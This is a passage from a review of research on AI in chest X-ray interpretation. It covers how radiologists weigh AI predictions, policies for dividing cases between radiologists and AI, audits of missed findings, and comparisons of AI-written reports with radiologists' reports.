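| Panel's verdict, clear cases only | +0.7 ± 0.8 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Other participants who had the history | +0.8 ± 0.8 | −1.4 ± 0.8 |
| Other participants who had only the X-ray | +1.9 ± 0.8 | +0.3 ± 0.8 |

The benefit of patient history is largest when the people who set the standard for correct answers also had the history, and it disappears when they had only the X-ray. The X-ray-only standard is biased against the history because it counts anything radiologists correctly learn from the notes as an error. The true benefit is probably between these two estimates, so the history may help a little, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

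The contrast between the AI and the patient history is also weaker in the second row, where both help about equally. That row uses the panel's average probability as the standard, so a radiologist gains nothing by exaggerating. The safest conclusion is that the AI's average effect was small, and that whether it helped or hurt depends on the standard.

The AI's advantage over radiologists also depends on the standard used. It beats 78% of them when the standard is the panel's verdict, but only 61% in clear cases, and fewer than half when the standard is the other participants' average. The five specialists on the panel may have been better judges, or the participants may have shared habits that neither the specialists nor the AI had.

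### Giving the AI too little weight

To explain why an accurate AI didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists change their minds. The model uses odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds before)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given prediction is among patients with the finding than among those without it. For an ideal user, *b* and *d* both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated *d* was 0.88, meaning they kept most of their original opinion. Their estimated *b* was only 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight.

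Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, only less than they should. The researchers therefore considered whether radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray often respond to the same features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests. An ideal user would consider how much the AI's prediction adds among patients whom the radiologist already judges alike. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent instead interprets it as if the patient had been chosen at random.

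The fake model described earlier, whose output was the report plus random noise, is an extreme case. For a patient with a positive report, treating a "high" output as independent evidence would raise the estimated chance of illness from 67% to 90%, when it should stay at 67%.

This error can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of all patients have an airspace opacity, as do 30% of the patients to whom the AI assigns a 30% probability. For a random patient, that prediction multiplies the odds of an opacity by 2.4. If a radiologist was already 60% sure of an opacity (odds of 1.5) and treats the prediction as independent of their own assessment, they would raise the odds to 3.6, or a probability of 78%.

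But when a radiologist is 60% sure, the AI usually gives more than 30%, because both estimates are based on the same white patch. An output of only 30% suggests the patch is weaker evidence of an opacity than the radiologist thought. If half of the patients with this combination of estimates have an opacity, the radiologist should lower the estimate from 60% to 50%, not raise it to 78%.

With the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the radiologist would end up at about 64%. Giving the AI too little weight thus limits the error from double counting. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without also correcting the double counting, could worsen their estimates in cases like this one.

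The data fit this explanation fairly well. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the researchers calculated that an ideal user would have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, double counting implied a change in the opposite direction from the correct one. There, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average gap by 4.2 points, while an ideal user would have reduced it by 8.5. A model with both errors fit the data much better than two models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap.

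However, the ideal user's answers are estimates. The calculation assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything in their reading that overlaps with the AI's reading, and it scores the ideal user against the panel's verdicts.

Some of the harm may also have occurred simply because the AI's predictions were too high. In Design 1, they averaged 31%, although the panel found airspace opacity in about 16% of cases and cardiomediastinal abnormality in 13%. A radiologist who took a prediction of 40% literally would often raise an estimate too far, even without double counting. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or had mistaken beliefs about the AI. The difference matters because recalibrating the AI's probabilities would be much easier than retraining radiologists.

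### The AI, the radiologist or both?

If radiologists often misuse the AI's predictions, showing them a prediction for every case is a poor policy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or to a radiologist who does. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per case and the AI costs nothing.

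For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%. In most of these cases, the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. When the AI gives a finding a very low probability, a radiologist who sees the prediction does worse than the AI alone and is no faster than without it. When the probability is intermediate, the prediction tends to mislead the radiologist.

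If radiologists used the AI's predictions ideally, the best policy would assign far more cases to a radiologist working with the AI. The advice to have radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on how these radiologists used this AI, and better training or a better display could change it. The experiment suggests consulting radiologists on the cases where their judgment adds most, as does the study of CheXpert cases that radiologists can tell apart but models cannot.

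The policy also considers one finding at a time, but a hospital has to read the whole X-ray. Suppose the AI predicts with high confidence that there is no airspace opacity, but its prediction about the heart is uncertain. A radiologist still has to open the image, so relying on the AI for the opacity saves little of the $10. Substantial savings would come only from X-rays on which the AI's predictions could safely be used for every finding.

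### Putting a price on each consultation

A newer analysis of Collab-CXR reached a somewhat different conclusion. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose among the same three options using both the X-ray and the AI's prediction. They used only the Design 1 readings without patient history, training on 259 patients and testing on the other 65, with two findings each.

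They scored each decision as one minus the gap between the probability and the panel's verdict, and subtracted a cost whenever the network consulted a radiologist. A cost of 0.02 means that a consultation is worthwhile only if it brings the probability at least two percentage points closer to the verdict on average. The network divided the 130 test decisions as follows:

| Cost per consultation | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
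|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 43 | 69 |
| 0.02 | 94 | 29 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 125 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.10 or more | 130 | 0 | 0 |

When consultations were free, the network assigned more than half of the decisions to a radiologist with the AI, but the split differed between the two X-ray findings. For airspace opacity, it assigned 39 decisions to the radiologist alone and 22 to the radiologist with the AI, which agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' advice to keep them apart. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, it assigned 47 of the 65 decisions to the radiologist with the AI, which seems to contradict that advice.

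Those 47 consultations seem to have helped little. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the network's choices scored 0.768, the same as using the AI alone for every patient. For airspace opacity, they scored 0.795, compared with 0.697 for the AI alone and 0.771 for always using a radiologist with the AI. The new analysis therefore gives good reason to consult radiologists about airspace opacity, but little reason to think they should usually work with the AI.

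Even the result for airspace opacity may overstate the radiologists' value. The score uses the same gap that rewards exaggeration, so an AI that gives many middling probabilities scores poorly even if it ranks patients well. Recalibrating the AI might have improved its score without any input from radiologists. With only 65 test patients and no confidence intervals, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could also be due to chance.

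Leaving out the patient history also removes one of the main reasons to ask a radiologist. Gao and colleagues point out that the history could be added as another option at a higher cost. Still, consultations fall steeply as the price rises, which shows that most of them brought only a small expected benefit.

In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the original experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. The work could be divided by case, with the AI handling some X-rays alone, or by step, for example with the AI gathering the patient's history before a radiologist reads the image. The experiment gives some support to dividing work by case, but it doesn't test dividing it by step, because the AI did the same job as the radiologists in every condition.

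### Which radiologists gain from the AI?

A single policy for all radiologists could be wrong for many of them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for characteristics that predict who benefits. They studied 140 of the 227 radiologists from the same experiment, so their results don't independently confirm its findings.

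Across 15 findings, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better on a 100-point scale. This range is substantial compared with the radiologists' average errors without the AI, which ran from about 6 to 14 points. Some of the variation is chance, because many radiologists read only 30 cases with the AI and 30 without. After adjusting for this, the half who benefited more improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

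Radiologists' years of experience, chest specialisation and previous use of AI tools did not significantly predict who would benefit. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more than stronger ones either.

Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of cases and their improvement with the AI on another, because someone who happens to do badly on a set of cases without the AI will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without help. When they deliberately used the same cases for both measurements, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain much more.

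The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more than who was reading. When the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average, radiologists improved by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, they got worse by 16.8 points. Such large errors were rare, affecting 371 judgments compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group, but the decline suggests that radiologists can't reliably recognise a bad prediction.

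Predictions that were too low also did less harm than predictions that were too high, and moderately low ones even helped. This may be because the radiologists' own estimates were too high. For the two broad findings, they gave an average probability of 23%, while the panel found them in about 15% of cases. A prediction that was too low would move many of these estimates in the right direction.

Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses all 227 radiologists and offers a more promising predictor of who gains from the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Martin found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because people need to know how often they are wrong to decide when to defer to the AI. A hospital could use a short test to measure how realistic a radiologist's view is. But until someone confirms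 the result elsewhere, it is safer to test each radiologist with the actual AI before deciding whether to provide it.

### Five years of AI in a hospital system

The participants used the AI for at most a few sessions, so the experiment can't show how they would behave after years of using it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a large academic hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. That study covered 117,063 CT scans, not chest X-rays. The AI also gave a yes-or-no answer and moved suspicious scans to the front of the queue, so the task was quite different from the one in the experiment.

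When the AI detected no clot, radiologists agreed in 97% of cases, and when it detected one, they agreed in 84%. They rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less willing to challenge it. These explanations have opposite implications for patients, and we can't tell from agreement rates which is right.

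Agreement with the AI also doesn't show that it influenced the diagnosis, because most radiologists would have recognised an obvious clot without help. Measuring the AI's influence requires knowing what the same radiologists would have concluded without it, and Agarwal and colleagues' experiment provides that comparison.

Follow-up scans give only limited evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan that soon, and they probably weren't typical.

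The number of scans rose by 16%, while diagnoses did not slow and deaths did not clearly change. This is reassuring, but the hospitals introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022, a period that includes the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many other things also changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues present these results as descriptive and plan a separate study of cause and effect.

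The strongest parallel with the experiment is the variation between radiologists. Even after five years, some rejected about half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Experience didn't clearly predict who would agree with the AI, just as it didn't predict who would benefit in the experiment.

### What a reading without a patient can show

Nobody's treatment depended on the readings in the experiment, so the radiologists might have taken less care than usual. To check, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with the radiologists who originally reported the same X-rays at Stanford. For the two broad findings, both groups disagreed with the panel 19.4% of the time. Offering some participants a chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy also made no significant difference, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the AI didn't help.

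The comparison is less reassuring for a wider set of findings. If uncertain statements in the original reports count as negative, the reports disagreed with the panel 6.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the participants. If they count as positive, the difference is not significant. The comparison also depends on software that reduced the original reports to labels.

Real stakes could also change how radiologists use AI predictions. A radiologist who overrules an AI and misses a cancer may have to explain that decision in court, which could make radiologists more willing to follow positive predictions. In practice, they can also call the treating doctor or recommend a CT scan instead of settling on a probability. They usually compare the image with earlier ones too, but none of the patients in the experiment had any. The experiment is good evidence of how seeing a prediction changes a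 radiologist's judgment of a single image, but weaker evidence of how it would change a patient's care.

Unlike a written report, the sliders required a probability even for findings that a radiologist would normally leave out. The increase in AUC from 0.85 to 0.88 therefore measures what radiologists' judgments add to the AI, and their reports could add less. But a report can include details that a single probability can't, such as the size of an opacity or why it looks more like scarring than infection. Editing an AI-drafted report is a different task from both using sliders and writing a report.

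As AI becomes routine, it will be harder to tell from ordinary reports what a model adds. Radiologists wrote the MIMIC-CXR reports between 2011 and 2016, almost certainly without seeing predictions from models like these. If radiologists see a model's output before they write, their reports will include some of its information, and the model will seem to add less to the report even if it improved the diagnosis. To measure the model's contribution fairly, a hospital would have to record the radiologist's opinion before showing the prediction, or withhold the prediction in a random sample of cases.

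## Missed findings and AI-written reports, compared with the issued report

In an audit of signed reports, the radiologist's opinion is independent of the model because the model analyzes the X-ray only after the radiologist has finished. Software compares the model's findings with the text of the report, and other radiologists judge the disagreements. Some researchers have a model write a whole report, then ask radiologists to compare it with the one the hospital issued.

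### Reports that hospitals had already corrected

Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, searched the records of seven Massachusetts hospitals and found 3,469 chest X-ray reports with an addendum, a note that a radiologist adds after signing. Most addenda dealt with matters such as typing errors or the wrong template, but 279 corrected a finding that the radiologist had missed or put on the wrong side. The researchers ran the X-rays through qXR, a commercial model made by Qure.ai, which employs some of the authors.

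The paper's counts for individual findings imply that qXR detected 222 of 243 missed or mislabelled findings (91%) and raised five false alarms, all for pleural effusion. The abstract gives 96%, and the misses and false alarms for effusion seem to be swapped in one table.

Almost every X-ray in the sample had something to find, so the low number of false alarms means little. The reported specificity of 100% for lung nodules is based on a single X-ray without a nodule. The choice of cases also helped the model. Kaviani and colleagues kept 279 addenda and excluded 302 about findings that qXR doesn't assess, such as lines, diaphragmatic hernias and broken collarbones. If they had included both groups, qXR would have caught fewer than half of the errors.

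A report also gets an addendum only if somebody notices the mistake, perhaps because a later scan revealed it or the treating doctor asked about it. The sample therefore leaves out missed findings that nobody noticed later, the cases where a model could help most.

Many of the corrected findings turned out to be harmless. Of 34 patients who had a CT scan because of a missed nodule, three had a biopsy, and two of these had cancer. The other 31 nodules stayed the same on later images. The missed pneumothoraces were more serious, since all of those patients had a chest tube. The paper doesn't report whether the tube was already visible on the X-ray. If it was, qXR could have relied on the tube instead of detecting the pneumothorax itself.

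### Audits of routine reports

Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, audited routine work at an NHS trust in the English West Midlands. One program checked 9,865 chest X-rays for pneumothorax and rib fractures, and another checked the reports for the same findings. Two senior radiologists reviewed every case where the image program found something the report seemed to miss, and a third settled disagreements.

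The software flagged 33 pneumothoraces and 36 rib fractures. The radiologists confirmed two of the fractures and rejected the other 67 flags.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that their radiologists miss far fewer findings than the 3% to 5% that earlier estimates suggest. But those estimates cover all kinds of finding, and this audit looked for only two kinds, on X-rays. At its default settings, the image program had a sensitivity of only 50% for rib fractures and 65% for pneumothorax. Nobody reviewed the X-rays it didn't flag, so the two confirmed fractures are a minimum.

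In the same audit, the radiologists confirmed 61 of 261 flags on CT scans. Of the 109 flags for lung nodules, 65 arose because the text program didn't recognise a nodule that the radiologist had described, sometimes with a word such as "lesion". Without a human check, all 65 would have looked like information that the model added to the report.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit of 25,104 X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. Software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit flagged 5,289 X-rays where its findings differed from the radiologist's report. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reduced these to 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35: 25 nodules, six small pneumothoraces and four consolidations. One of the nodules, on an X-ray reported as normal,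 was a metastasis of ovarian cancer.

Topff and colleagues also cite an audit by Hwang and colleagues (2022) of 4,208 X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. The audit found 103 relevant misses and 591 false alarms.

| Audit | Cases | Flags | Confirmed | Rejected | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaviani and colleagues | 279 corrected reports | 227 | 222 | 5 | 98% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 4,208 "normal" X-rays | 694 | 103 | 591 | 15% |
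| Bhatia and colleagues | 9,865 routine X-rays | 69 | 2 | 67 | 3% |
| Topff and colleagues | 25,104 routine X-rays | 5,289 | 35 | 5,254 | 0.7% |

The choice of cases probably explains most of the difference between the top row and the others, although the programs and the definitions of a relevant miss also differ. In routine work, radiologists have already reported most of what a model can find, so most disagreements are the model's mistakes. Some rejected flags in the Dutch audit were real but unimportant findings, or findings the report covered in vague terms such as "known extensive disease".

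Checking flags can be worth the effort even if very few are confirmed. Oxipit's radiologist reviewed all 5,289 cases in less than five hours, or under nine minutes for each confirmed miss. That left only about three seconds per case, so the radiologist may have dismissed some real misses.

An audit like this can show that a radiologist missed something that colleagues accept once the software points it out, but it can't establish disease that radiologists are unable to see. The Dutch hospitals' radiologists rejected seven of the 47 findings because they weren't unequivocally present, so the audit would have counted even an early tumour among them as a false alarm. It also didn't review disease that both the model and the report missed, or findings that only the report contained.

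Danish researchers seem to have found a much higher miss rate. According to Topff and colleagues, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the same Oxipit algorithm and found that it detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists' reports identified 72.3%. But that version of the algorithm was meant to clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, so it had to treat anything doubtful as abnormal, which raises the detection rate. The Danish figure is also a share of abnormal X-rays and probably includes many minor abnormalities, whereas the Dutch figure is a share of all X-rays and counts only misses that could affect the patient.

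The reviewing radiologist also rejected most of the AI's flags in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a 2026 audit of chest CT scans. The AI's nodule findings differed from the report in 546 of 650 examinations, and the radiologist agreed with the report in all but two of those 546. Better comparison software could remove many false alarms. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a language model given both reports and image evidence detected 97.7% of inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 0.6% of consistent items. Fixed rules detected 85.5% and wrongly flagged 24.4%. If the language model did equally well on whole reports with the Dutch miss rate, it would raise four or five false alarms for each real miss, instead of 150. However, it might do worse in a new hospital, a limitation stated in the paper.

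### Flamingo-CXR and the reports it was compared with

*Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) evaluated Flamingo-CXR, a Google model that writes the findings and impression from a frontal X-ray. Sixteen radiologists in India compared the model's reports with the originals for 304 examinations from MIMIC-CXR and 250 from a group of Indian hospitals, without knowing which report was which. Two radiologists judged each case.

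The panel rated the AI report as equal or better 43% of the time for MIMIC-CXR and 60% of the time for the Indian hospitals. The journal version, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), reports that at least half the panel rated the AI report as equal or better in 56.1% of intensive care cases and 77.7% of Indian cases.

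That standard is generous, because if two radiologists each picked a report at random, at least one would pick the AI's in 75% of cases, and letting them call the reports equal would raise the figure further. The AI did best on Indian X-rays without relevant abnormalities, where there is little to get wrong and its reports met the standard in 94% of cases.

For abnormal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the radiologists also found an average of 0.41 errors per AI report and 0.13 per original. For abnormal Indian X-rays, the AI reports had slightly fewer errors than the originals, averaging 0.12 compared with 0.15. Tanno and colleagues suggest that the MIMIC-CXR reports are harder to imitate because they are more detailed and less formulaic.

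Wrong findings were the most common error in both kinds of report. Otherwise, the AI tended to get the location wrong, while radiologists tended to misjudge severity. The AI also miscounted objects, for example by confusing one-wire pacemakers with two-wire ones. In one case, it correctly described an effusion where the original report had wrongly mentioned thickening of the lining around the lung.

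Such differences suggest that the AI and radiologists could correct each other. In the journal version, 24.8% of the Indian cases had a clinically significant error in both reports, 22.8% only in the AI's, and 14.0% only in the radiologist's. So the AI's report had no significant error in about 36% of the cases where the radiologist's report had one.

However, inconsistent marking could produce the same pattern. Suppose radiologists checked two identical copies of a report, with an independent 40% chance of marking an error in each. They would mark an error in only the first copy 24% of the time, and in only the second another 24%. The raters also lacked the earlier X-rays and patient history that the original radiologists had, so they may have marked some correct statements as mistakes.

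### MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic

The evaluation of MAIRA-X shows how inconsistently radiologists mark errors. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed the model with 2.4 million of the clinic's chest X-ray examinations, and it can use earlier images and reports as well as the current X-ray. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists compare its reports with the originals, again without knowing which was which. Three radiologists rated each of the 561 examinations analyzed. About half came from a set in which every patient had a line or tube, such as a feeding tube or a catheter in a large vein.

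| Share of reports with | MAIRA-X | Original |
|---|---|---|
| A critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| A critical error, after senior review | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Something missing | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| A sentence that needed correcting | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| No changes needed | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Only one of the three reviewers noticed more than 80% of the errors. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-examined every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. This reduced the number of critical errors counted in the original reports by more than half, but the number in the MAIRA-X reports by only a third. Critical errors were then about 2.6 times as common in the MAIRA-X reports as in the originals, up from 1.5 times before the review.

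Sharma and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that 97.4% of MAIRA-X's sentences were acceptable, compared with 97.7% of the radiologists'. A report can contain many correct sentences and one dangerous mistake, so these similar percentages do not show that the reports were almost equivalent. MAIRA-X was weak at recognising misplaced lines and tubes, which often need immediate attention. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every device on the image.

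These rates don't measure how often MAIRA-X was right where the radiologist was wrong, so they can't show how much it would add to the original reports.

### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one of five models did better than the issued reports. The study covers 478 patients who came to Seoul National University Hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. The models wrote reports from the X-ray alone, and three chest radiologists rated these and the issued reports without knowing their sources.

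| Report written by | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Acceptable with at most minor changes | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma (Google) | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

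A hallucination here means a statement that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image.

AIRead's lead calls for some caution. Lim and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists two of its five authors as affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes the model. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, so the raters could often have guessed which one a radiologist wrote. They also judged all six reports on a patient together, so if AIRead mentioned a faint opacity, a rater could look for it, accept it and then mark down the radiologist for leaving it out.

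A doctors' strike also left specialists covering emergency shifts on top of their usual work during part of the study. The extra work can't explain the whole gap, because residents' reports from before the strike had significant misses in 13.3% of ratings, compared with 15.8% for the specialists' reports.

The CT scans provide a reference standard that doesn't depend on what the raters could see on the X-ray:

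| Finding on CT | Patients with it | In radiologists' reports | In AIRead's reports | Radiologists' false positives | AIRead's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 156 | 200 | 33 | 65 |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 87 | 138 | 7 | 22 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 | 41 | 11 | 46 |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 16 | 65 | 7 | 89 |

AIRead found 44 more real opacities and 51 more real effusions than the radiologists reported, so it must have found at least that many that their reports left out. The radiologists may also have reported some that AIRead missed, but the totals can't show how many.

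AIRead also raised about twice as many false alarms for opacities, so it may have had a lower threshold for mentioning doubtful ones. For effusions, it found 51 more with only 15 more false alarms, which suggests that it detected them better. The difference for enlarged hearts probably reflects reporting habits. A radiologist writing a five-word report for an emergency doctor may leave out an enlarged heart unrelated to the patient's fever.

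CT is much better than a panel at revealing disease that is hard to see on an X-ray, but using it as the reference also counts disease that an X-ray can't show. Neither the radiologists nor any of the five models reported any of the 10 cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs. Unlike most people who have a chest X-ray, these patients also had a CT scan on the same day. AIRead might add less to the reports of patients whose doctors saw no need for a CT scan.

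### General-purpose models in 2026

The models in Seoul were built for medical images. General-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini have improved quickly, so scores from even a year ago probably understate what they can do.

*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* shows part of this progress on questions about many kinds of medical image. In late 2023, GPT-4 Turbo answered 45% correctly and did no better when given the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70% in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro made further progress in using the images. Claude models gained a little from the images, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant benefit. A high score on a radiology examination can therefore come largely from the text of the questions.

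*CheXpercept* (2026) tested slightly newer models on chest X-rays in stages. At the first stage, GPT-5.4 was right for about 85% of X-rays with a lesion and 83% of those without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for about 94% and 81%. Both did much worse at the later stages. In cases that required a revision, GPT-5.4 was right at the fourth stage only 1.3% of the time if it had to pass the earlier stages itself, and 30.5% of the time if it started from correct earlier answers. A model at this level could help flag X-rays for attention, but a radiologist shouldn't rely on it for a detailed description.

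*HalluCXR* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 71% for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it uses the word "hallucination" much more broadly than Lim and colleagues do. BiomedCLIP, a model that doesn't generate text, had a rate of 62%, so the measure must include ordinary mistakes about which findings are present. The measure also relies on keyword matching. The rates are evidence that these models made many errors, but not that they invented things in 71% of their answers.

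Radiologists have also preferred specialised models. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists from three institutions chose among several models' reports. Each radiologist picked Harrison.Rad 1 most often, between 39% and 67% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 least often, between 6% and 9%. Mall and colleagues work for the company that makes Harrison.Rad, though the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In a separate evaluation, 113 participants rated Harrison.Rad 1's reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time and radiologists' reports 79.6% of the time.

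MedGemma, a smaller specialised model, came closer to the issued reports. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts rated its reports on MIMIC-CXR as good as or better than the originals for 68% of normal examinations and 49% of abnormal ones. They thought 81% of its reports would lead to the same or better clinical decisions.

Many tests of general-purpose models can't show whether a model adds anything to a report. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4,500 yes-or-no questions about CheXpert images. Most of the correct answers must have come from report labels, so a model would lose points for correctly identifying a finding that the radiologist had missed.

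### When the radiologist edits a draft

Developers mostly intend report-writing models to produce drafts for a radiologist to correct. Tanno and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They inserted a radiologist's corrections into the AI reports in which that radiologist had found an error, then asked other radiologists to compare each corrected report with the original report.

| At least one of two raters thought the report equal or better | MIMIC-CXR | Indian hospitals |
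|---|---|---|
| AI draft | 54% | 63% |
| AI draft after editing | 66% | 80% |

Editing clearly helped, but the edited draft had a second reader, while the original report was one radiologist's work. The comparison lacks a control in which the same radiologists edited the original reports, which might have improved as much. However, some edits were clumsy, such as replacing a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly", and raters may have marked those reports down for their style.

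The experiment also doesn't show how a radiologist would treat a draft in ordinary work. The editors' task was to look for errors, and they didn't know whether a person or a machine had written the report. A busy radiologist with a fluent draft might read it first and then look at the X-ray mainly to confirm it. Psychologists call this tendency to stay too close to a starting point "anchoring". Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave AI probabilities too little weight, but a finished report could have a different effect because accepting it takes less work than changing it.

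Suppose a model's drafts omit 20% of important findings, a radiologist working alone also misses 20%, and the two sets of misses are unrelated. If the radiologist reads the X-ray independently and then adds the draft's correct findings, only 4% of findings remain unreported. If anchoring on the draft makes the radiologist overlook half of the omitted findings they would otherwise have caught, 12% remain unreported. If it makes them overlook all of those findings, 20% remain unreported, the same as with the draft alone.

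At 12%, the hospital would still miss fewer findings than before, and might not notice that it had lost half the possible improvement. The final reports would also contain less information that the model lacks. Future models trained on those reports would learn some of the earlier model's omissions as if radiologists had confirmed them.

Omissions are a particular concern because the draft contains no wrong sentence for the radiologist to notice. Apart from critical errors, they were also where MAIRA-X fell furthest behind the original reports. Sharma and colleagues warn that radiologists may approve a draft without noticing what it leaves out, but they didn't test this. Researchers could do so by removing findings from accurate drafts and comparing how often radiologists restore them with how often the same radiologists report similar findings when writing without a draft.

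A hospital can avoid anchoring by having the radiologist write the report before the software checks it, as in the Dutch audit. The radiologist then loses any time an AI draft would save, but neither Sharma and colleagues nor Tanno and colleagues measured that saving.
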